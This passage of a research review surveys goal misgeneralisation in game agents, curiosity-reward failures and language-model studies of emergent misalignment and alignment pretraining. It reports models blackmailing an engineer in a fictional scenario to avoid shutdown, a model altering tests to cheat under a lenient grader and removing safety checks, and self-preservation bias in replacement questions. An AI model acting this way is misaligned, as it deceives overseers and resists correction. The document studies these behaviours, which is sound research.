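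The last game contained keys and chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each opening used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and the agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

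An agent may also learn more than one goal. These agents had two connected parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. In the coin game, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ended the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials, even though this took it away from where the critic's estimates were highest. A single correct reward had produced two different proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the actor.

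Langosco and colleagues also tested their statistical definition of goal misgeneralisation in a small grid. One policy reliably went to where the goal used to be, and they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that it was pursuing some goal. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and the probability for it was about 7 per cent. The definition therefore distinguished pursuing a wrong goal from incompetence, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

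### Goals left over from earlier training

These experiments each tested a proxy the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young instead measured a large number of agents' preferences without deciding beforehand which would count as failures.

Their agents moved around mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each maze contained a goal object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, every other step deducted 0.1, and the attempt ended after 200 steps. Twelve agents trained on a single object. Another 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second object, for 108 in all. Brown and Young later added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no points, bringing the total to 298.

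They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent made 100 attempts with each of the 276 possible pairs.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted chance that the agent chooses A over B is

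1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 400 points, for example, gives A about a 91 per cent chance. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could describe its preferences. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73 per cent of cases across all the agents, compared with about half for guessing. So in unfamiliar mazes, most of the agents' choices fitted a stable ranking that nobody had trained them to have.

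Shape generally influenced the ranking more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured colour over shape, as the agent in the yellow gem experiment had, so no single rule predicts which feature an agent will learn to pursue, even in these simple worlds.

Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature and largely failed to produce a preference for the new feature.

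Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. In a simplified version with invented figures, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the goal's total value reaches 1. (The real model lets some features change faster than others.) Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross starts with a total of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 0.5 equally to colour and shape, so red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. An agent trained only on the red cross would have valued the cross shape at 0.5, twice as much.

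The full model has 57 parameters, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Even when Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance. A version that used only the latest stage did considerably worse. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so what an agent has trained on seems to matter more than the order.

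This could matter for the claim about understanding the world, because language models usually learn to predict text first and to do tasks later. If tendencies from the first stage persist, a world-understanding objective might still affect a model after it trains on tasks. But both stages in this experiment rewarded agents for reaching objects, so it shows only that a goal learned from one task can persist after training on another. Brown and Young also used one type of network and trained each agent once, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the training sequence from chance.

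### Training for the worst case

Moving the coin works only if the designers know to move it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training objective that would automatically find levels that expose a wrong goal.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises *expected value*, V, the total reward a policy earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The average covers all the training levels, so a rare level has little influence on it. *Regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of what was possible:

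regret in a level = V of the best policy for that level − V of this policy.

The alternative objective, *minimax expected regret*, looks for the policy with the smallest regret in whichever mixture of levels is worst for it.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. The cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1 per cent. The maximum score in any level is 1. One mouse always goes to the corner without error, and the other goes to the cheese but is a little clumsy.

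| Policy | Score with cheese in corner | Score with cheese elsewhere | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese, clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training for expected value favours the mouse with the wrong goal, while training for minimax regret strongly favours the other mouse. A perfect cheese-seeker would do better than both on either objective, but training usually stops before producing one.

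Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the goal and the proxy reward different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training levels, a trained policy whose expected value is within ε of the best possible may still follow the proxy everywhere. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible will also score within ε of the best possible after deployment, as long as the new situations belong to the range from which training could choose.

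Maximising the worst score would not give the same protection. If the cheese is walled off in one level, every policy scores 0 there, so every policy's worst score is 0, whether the policy is good or bad. Regret in that level is also 0 for every policy, because none could have scored higher, so training based on regret can ignore the level.

In practice, a second program, the adversary, estimates the agent's regret in many levels, stores the levels with the highest regret, and gives them to the agent more often. A more advanced version also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones. The program can estimate regret by comparing the agent's current score in a level with the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. The researchers also tried an idealised version that calculated the best possible score.

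They tested these methods in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a new version of the keys and chests game. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and key games until the goal and the proxy differed in about 10 per cent of training levels. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough. In the original coin game, 2 per cent had been enough, so the amount of variety an agent needs evidently depends on the task.

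The regret methods usually needed a much smaller share of revealing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced agents with the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The most advanced adversary, with exact regret calculations, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. With no revealing levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

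The one clear exception was the key game, where the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past scores. The revealing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score in them by luck. The adversary therefore underestimated how much better the agent could have done and concentrated on the wrong levels.

Changing the mathematical form of an objective can therefore reduce goal misgeneralisation without changing what the objective rewards. The mouse is still rewarded for cheese and has no more reason to value knowledge than before. But the method requires the reward to be correct in the rare cases. If the developers of Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter used this method, the adversary might find the dust storm, but the developers would still mark the wrong answer as correct.

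### Rewarding prediction errors

A curious agent can get rewards without a score from the game. In the most common design, a network predicts what the agent will see after its next action, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. The network then learns from what the agent saw, so a familiar corridor gradually stops producing a reward and the agent moves on to things the network can't yet predict.

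In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no points from the game and no signal that a game had ended. Predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. The researchers instead had the network predict a summary of the screen. One type of summary came from a network with fixed random parameters. Another, called *inverse dynamics features*, came from a network trained to identify the action the agent had just taken, so it mostly captured things the agent could control.

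In 75 per cent of the Atari games, curious agents using inverse dynamics features scored more than an agent making random moves. Curious agents using random features did so in 70 per cent. In a large experiment on Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents also learned to avoid dying, even without a penalty for it, because dying took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it.

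These results are encouraging evidence that curiosity can lead to behaviour people want, but Burda and colleagues suggest that they depend a lot on how the games were designed. Designers guide players through a game by showing them something new when they make progress, so an agent that seeks novelty will often play well. When novelty and progress don't go together, a curious agent can do worse than random play, as happened in Ice Hockey and Atlantis.

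In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agents kept the ball in play instead of trying to win. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software stopped responding properly. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the curious agent did better in a bowling game than agents trained directly on the score, apparently because the scoreboard flashed in a hard-to-predict way after each strike. From the results alone, it would have seemed to be trying to win.

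### The television in the maze

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck on noise, like the early knowledge-seeking agent that would keep watching coin tosses indefinitely. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to Schmidhuber's 1991 work in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*.

Burda and colleagues tested whether a television would distract a curious agent from finding a goal in a maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, so they never received a reward to learn from. Agents that also got a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added the television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned much more slowly, because it could earn curiosity rewards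 by changing channels. In some runs, it still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

Inverse dynamics features leave out much of what an agent can't affect, which should have helped. But this agent had the remote control, so what appeared on the screen depended partly on its actions.

OpenAI then developed *random network distillation*. A fixed random network converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the same screen. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is low on familiar screens and high on new ones. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the second network no longer has to predict random outcomes. OpenAI described the method as immune to the television problem. An agent trained on this reward and the ordinary game score averaged 10,000 points over nine runs of Montezuma's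 Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards in which the average human score is about 4,700.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the original prediction task but trained the network to predict how noisy each result would be as well. They subtracted the predicted noise from the reward:

reward = squared prediction error − predicted noise.

Once the network has learned that a television is random, the two terms roughly cancel, so the agent gets almost no reward for watching it. In grid worlds with four or six rooms and no television, this agent explored about as well as an ordinary curious agent. When a television was present, the ordinary agent got stuck and only the new one explored much of the world.

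*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returned to an idea from 1991 and rewarded improvement instead of error. The reward is the logarithm of the network's expected error before its latest update, minus the logarithm of its current error. An agent earns log 8 − log 4, or about 0.69, if the expected error in a corridor was 8 and the error is now 4, but it earns nothing if the error on a television stays at 8. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The reward is therefore a practical quantity related to information gain, which the theorists recommended.

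One experiment compared several methods on MountainCar, a simple driving task, by dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counting how many each agent visited. In a noisy version of the task, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise | Relative loss |
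|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Rewarding improvement made the agent much less vulnerable to noise, but not immune. Without noise, it explored less than some of the older methods. With noise, its lead over the method based on disagreement among predictors is uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results varied a lot. Random network distillation, which OpenAI described as immune, lost more than a third of its coverage, possibly because it keeps treating random observations as new. Hou and colleagues say that exploring reliably despite such distractions remains an open problem.

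### Bad reward or wrong goal?

A curious agent that keeps changing television channels is better evidence of a badly chosen reward than of goal misgeneralisation, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a curious AI would end up with the wrong goal. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained for, but this agent collects a great deal of the curiosity reward its designers gave it.

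OpenAI's analysis of prediction error supports the same conclusion. An error can be large because the situation is new, because the outcome is random, or because the network lacks the information or capacity to predict it. The designers wanted to reward only novelty, but their formula rewarded all three. The television was also in the maze during training, so the agent was not in an unfamiliar situation when it failed. Similarly, the Pong agent received no reward for winning, so it didn't misgeneralise a goal of winning.

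This fault is at least partly fixable. The newer rewards come closer to measuring learning, and the agents get distracted less. But none of the fixes was designed to show what goal an agent has learned from a *good* curiosity reward. For example, the bowling agent's behaviour was consistent with a goal of getting strikes, seeing flashing lights or seeing whatever was hardest to predict. To find out which, researchers would have to stop its training and put it in a version of the game where each goal would lead to different behaviour.

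None of the studies discussed here compares curiosity or world-model training with task reward on a test of goal misgeneralisation. Burda and colleagues came closest when they trained curious agents on one level of Super Mario Bros. and moved them to others. The earlier training helped a lot on a level with similar colours, but less on one set at night instead of during the day. However, the agents kept training on curiosity in the new levels, and the researchers measured how well the agents' skills transferred, not which goals they had.

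Curiosity might help by giving an agent more varied experience. Variety in training prevented many of the failures with coins and cheese, and a curious agent should encounter more of it than one that always takes the shortest path to a reward. In a large world, it might discover that keys are sometimes useless. It could not have made a similar discovery in the coin game because, however thoroughly it explored, every level had the coin at the end. The regret method overcomes this limit by choosing or creating different levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as one possible source of such levels. This would use an understanding of the world to train a safer agent without making understanding the agent's goal.

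A direct comparison looks feasible with agents of this size. Researchers could reward one group for gaining information and another for finding cheese, in mazes where the information and the cheese were always behind closed doors. They would then stop training and test both groups in mazes where the information and the cheese lay in the open and the rooms behind the doors were empty. If both groups could still find their way around, the share of each group that kept opening doors would show how often its agents had learned opening doors as a proxy.

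## Experiments on language models trained for correct answers

Game-playing agents learn from rewards from the start, whereas a language model typically spends most of its training learning to predict text. Researchers call the model produced by this first stage a *base model*. Because it is trained only to predict, it is the nearest existing thing to an AI trained purely to understand the world, although it learns to predict what people write, whether or not that is true. Developers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and usually add reinforcement learning. Researchers can change the data or the reward at one of these stages to check whether training on the truth also improves a model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

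### Models trained only to predict text

Bengio and LawZero worry that a model trained to imitate people will pick up human tendencies such as self-protection. If so, base models should show signs of this before any reward training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text about AI.

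The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation facing an AI assistant and offered two possible actions. The misaligned action would help with almost any goal, such as by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

Two of the models also trained on synthetic documents about AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. These documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

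| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent in the first row is not evidence of a drive to survive. The differences between the rows show that base models do acquire tendencies from text, but the text that mattered here was about AIs. The filtered model still trained on a vast amount of human writing about ambition, fear and self-interest, yet it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. This is hard to explain if the choices came mainly from imitating human drives, and fits better with the idea that the model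 was predicting what an AI would do in such a story.

These tendencies partly survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning on conversations and safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on stories of well-behaved AIs. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise kept goals from their first stage of training. But in Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text.

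Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion about a commercial system. In 2025, they had reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*. The behaviour might have come from faulty rewards, or from the base model if later training had failed to remove it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in the longer version of that post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, that the base model was largely responsible.

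The researchers have several pieces of evidence. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as though it were playing a character from fiction. Training a base model on stories about admirable AIs, before the usual fine-tuning on conversations, also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller model, misbehaviour didn't increase, and the versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end.

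The last piece of evidence is weaker than the others. The reinforcement learning in that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether rewards for ordinary work, such as coding, had contributed to the original problem.

So Bengio is right that prediction can give a model undesirable tendencies without any reward for them, but these experiments don't show that the tendencies are human drives. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against a close resemblance. They let five models choose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the models either settled on one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. Most of the five were finished commercial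 products, however, so the difference could have arisen after the prediction stage.

### A key with no door

A model might also learn proxies from text, like those that game-playing agents learn from rewards. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by describing a maze to it in text and asking it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

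The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent picked up this key in 67 per cent of attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so about half the time.

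Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. If so, the model learned the association from training on other material, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to collect keys in the game itself.

But the experiment can't show which training material produced the association. After pretraining GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI trained it to reason and follow instructions, and the association could have come from either stage. Alternatively, the prompt's explanation of the symbols for keys and doors may have suggested that a key was worth collecting. Running the same mazes on a base model, with the key renamed as an object that has no role in games, would help to separate these explanations.

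Some of the agent's detours may also have come from mistakes about the maze's layout. In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched that reconstruction. This is a reason not to treat every detour as evidence of a goal, though it doesn't explain why the agent favoured the route with the key.

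### Training on wrong answers

The clearest evidence that correctness affects wider behaviour comes from experiments that deliberately remove it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code containing security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational.

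The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a version of Qwen specialised for coding. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per subject, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal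 or unethical acts.

Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Fine-tuning on a small set of wrong answers can be enough to make a language model's replies more harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then tried to provoke harmful replies with 320 prompts and scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful). The average score was 0.07 for the original models and 0.71 after fine-tuning. Both averages count only the worst of ten replies to each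 prompt, so they overstate how harmful the models usually were.

Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a model trained on bad car advice might go on to recommend bank robbery. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed the misalignment.

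Their explanation is that the base model must learn to imitate many kinds of character to predict text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice. This character would also suggest robbing banks. "Give wrong answers about cars" and "be a malicious character" both fit the training data, and the model learned something closer to the second.

Like goal misgeneralisation, this shows a gap between what developers train a model to do and what the model learns, though it isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense because the training data were faulty. It also raises the hope that training on correct answers might strengthen an honest and kind character.

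### Falsehood, harm or disbelief?

Wrong medical advice is both false and harmful, so an experiment on it can't show which of these matters. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent with the mildest errors to over 60 per cent with the worst.

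Harmful content is therefore not necessary for misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also argue that falsehood alone does not cause it. They estimated the original model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to true and false options in multiple-choice questions, and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The more strongly the model had disbelieved its training answers, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave the wrong answers to open-ended questions but still put a higher probability on the true options in multiple-choice questions.

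In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept the falsehoods the same and varied how deeply the model came to believe them. They took twelve facts from recent news and invented a false version of each. They generated one set of training examples by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. They generated the other set by describing a world in which the false version had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these prompts from the examples before training.

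The models trained on the second set believed the falsehoods more deeply, and for eleven of the twelve facts they became less misaligned. Among the models trained on the first set, misalignment correlated closely with how much belief in the true fact had survived (0.96 on one set of test questions). Something besides belief also affected misalignment, because the two kinds of training led to different amounts of it at the same level of surviving belief.

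If this explanation is right, what matters is closer to honesty than to accuracy. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest, and this did relatively little damage. Training a model to assert what it disbelieves teaches it to be dishonest, and that dishonesty generalised.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe by training it on true answers, because the developers will sometimes be right when the model is wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts a model's existing knowledge looks the same to the model as a false one. They implanted only false facts, so they did not measure whether surprising truths have the same effect. If they do, teaching a model about a scientific discovery that overturned its earlier beliefs could make it less trustworthy about everything else, which would be a serious drawback.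 Their results suggest that developers should give the model enough background to believe the discovery instead of just training it to repeat the conclusion.

In the opposite case, the model is right and the developers are wrong. This resembles Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter, which is rewarded for calling a dust storm sunny. Emergent misalignment suggests that the damage could spread beyond weather, because the reporter recognises the dust storm and would be trained to contradict its own belief.

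Other results fit the disbelief explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although a model should disbelieve obvious errors more strongly. Their scoring may partly explain this. The obviously wrong advice was often cartoonish, and models trained on it gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

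They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor, naturally written human answers to maths questions. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1 per cent of replies were misaligned. GPT-4o could presumably recognise many of the errors, but perhaps most were too mild to matter, as the mildest errors were in the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Or honest human mistakes may not suggest a malicious character the way deliberately bad advice does.

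Training data also need not be false to cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists cases from earlier work in which researchers caused it with aesthetic preferences, crude jokes about bodily functions, or facts that together implied a particular character. The survey describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. So the outcome depends partly on what the model learned earlier, which is consistent with the explanation based on characters.

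### How much correct answers help

Training on correct answers might repair behaviour that training on wrong answers has damaged. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 training steps with four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps.

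The repair was not quite complete. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps on a broader set of tests. The copy trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated data had reduced general misbehaviour more effectively than it had reduced the tendency to write insecure code.

Vaugrante and colleagues had more mixed results when they retrained their misaligned models on correct answers to the same 800 trivia questions. The harmfulness score of the largest GPT-4.1 model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to its original level, but the two smaller versions only partly recovered, and the average across the three sizes was still 0.43. When asked to choose between harmful and harmless intentions, the models averaged only 0.09. Both scores range from 0 to 1, but they aren't directly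 comparable because one counts the worst of ten replies. Still, the smaller models' stated intentions improved much more than their behaviour.

Neither experiment shows that the models recovered because their training data was correct. Secure code and correct health advice are also useful and harmless. Trivia answers are a better test, since a wrong one rarely hurts anybody, but Vaugrante and colleagues didn't compare correct answers with harmless text that is neither true nor false, such as poems. Training on any ordinary text might have moved the models back towards their usual behaviour.

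Repairing a damaged model is also different from improving a sound one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that fine-tuning their model on the true versions of the facts did not change its rate of worrying answers. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which left room for improvement because 7 per cent of its answers were already misaligned. Training on correct synthetic answers reduced this figure or left it about the same. Training on ordinary human-written answers, with no deliberate errors, sometimes raised it to as much as three times its original level, mostly by making existing problems more frequent.

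Training on correct data seems to help much less than training on deliberately wrong data hurts, and mostly correct data may not prevent the harm. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad health advice, a dataset with 25 per cent subtly wrong answers was enough to cause mild misalignment, while with code it took 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before the ordinary tests detected any problem.

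Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic substantially improved a model's conduct in unfamiliar situations by fine-tuning it on ethical reasoning and advice rather than factual accuracy. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, even though the tests required the AI to act for itself.

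This gives some support to the idea that understanding generalises better than imitation. But the model was learning why some actions are better than others, and the examples conveyed values that Anthropic had chosen, so this is not evidence that learning physics or history would have the same effect.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning is closer to the game-playing experiments than fine-tuning is, because the model receives only a score instead of complete answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with one of two automatic graders. One rewarded accurate answers and the other rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in several subjects, especially in a version of the model without safety training. In their private reasoning, models trained this way sometimes described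 themselves as a different character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

A further experiment compared a lenient grader with a strict one on the same programming tasks. The lenient grader did not detect when a model altered the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80 per cent of the time. The model trained with the strict grader almost never tried to cheat. Neither model gave malicious answers on the main set of prompts, but the cheating model became more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. Both tendencies decreased during training in the strictly graded model.

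That decrease is the best evidence in these studies that rewarding real success can improve honesty outside the task. However, it comes from a preliminary experiment on one family of models, and both graders rewarded completed programming tasks. The experiment shows the value of a grader that is hard to fool, which would be as useful for training a task-completing agent as for training a truth-seeking one.

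*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, which has studied models resisting shutdown, think this behaviour may come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. They reason that a model strongly rewarded for reaching a goal may learn to get round whatever stands in its way. If they are right, the claim that seeking truth makes an AI safer would be harder to defend, because training on maths problems rewards correct answers.

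A comparison of finished models offers some evidence against a simple version of this idea. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered every question twice, once in the role of the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model argued for keeping the old system when playing that role, but for switching when playing the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4, and was above 40 per cent for most models.

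Two of the models shared a base, Qwen3-30B. The version trained to reason with reinforcement learning showed the bias 33 per cent of the time, and the ordinary instruction-following version 77 per cent. Because they shared a base, learning to predict text can't by itself explain the difference.

Much of the benefit may come from thinking before answering instead of from a changed goal. Without retraining, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the bias 70 per cent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting and 38 per cent on its highest. The test may also measure something milder than a wish to survive, because a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it would get a high score. Migliarini and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour and don't claim that the models are conscious, but their test can't easily distinguish loyalty to a role from a goal that would persist without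 the role.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for well-calibrated probabilities, for example with the Brier score. Such a reward would be closer to Bengio's objective than rewarding a single correct answer, but researchers would still have to test how the model behaves on tasks other than forecasting.

### Honest but still harmful

Fine-tuning a single model isolates the effect of one change at a time. Ren and colleagues could not do this when they compared finished models on MASK, their test of honesty under pressure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such a fine-tuning experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent, although the training data concerned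 money, not lying under pressure.

The researchers then tried to restore the misaligned model's honesty without retraining it. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model, and pushed the misaligned model's activity in that direction while it was answering, a technique called *steering*. The honesty score rose to 79.4 per cent with one version of the method and 74.6 per cent with another, well above the original model's. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

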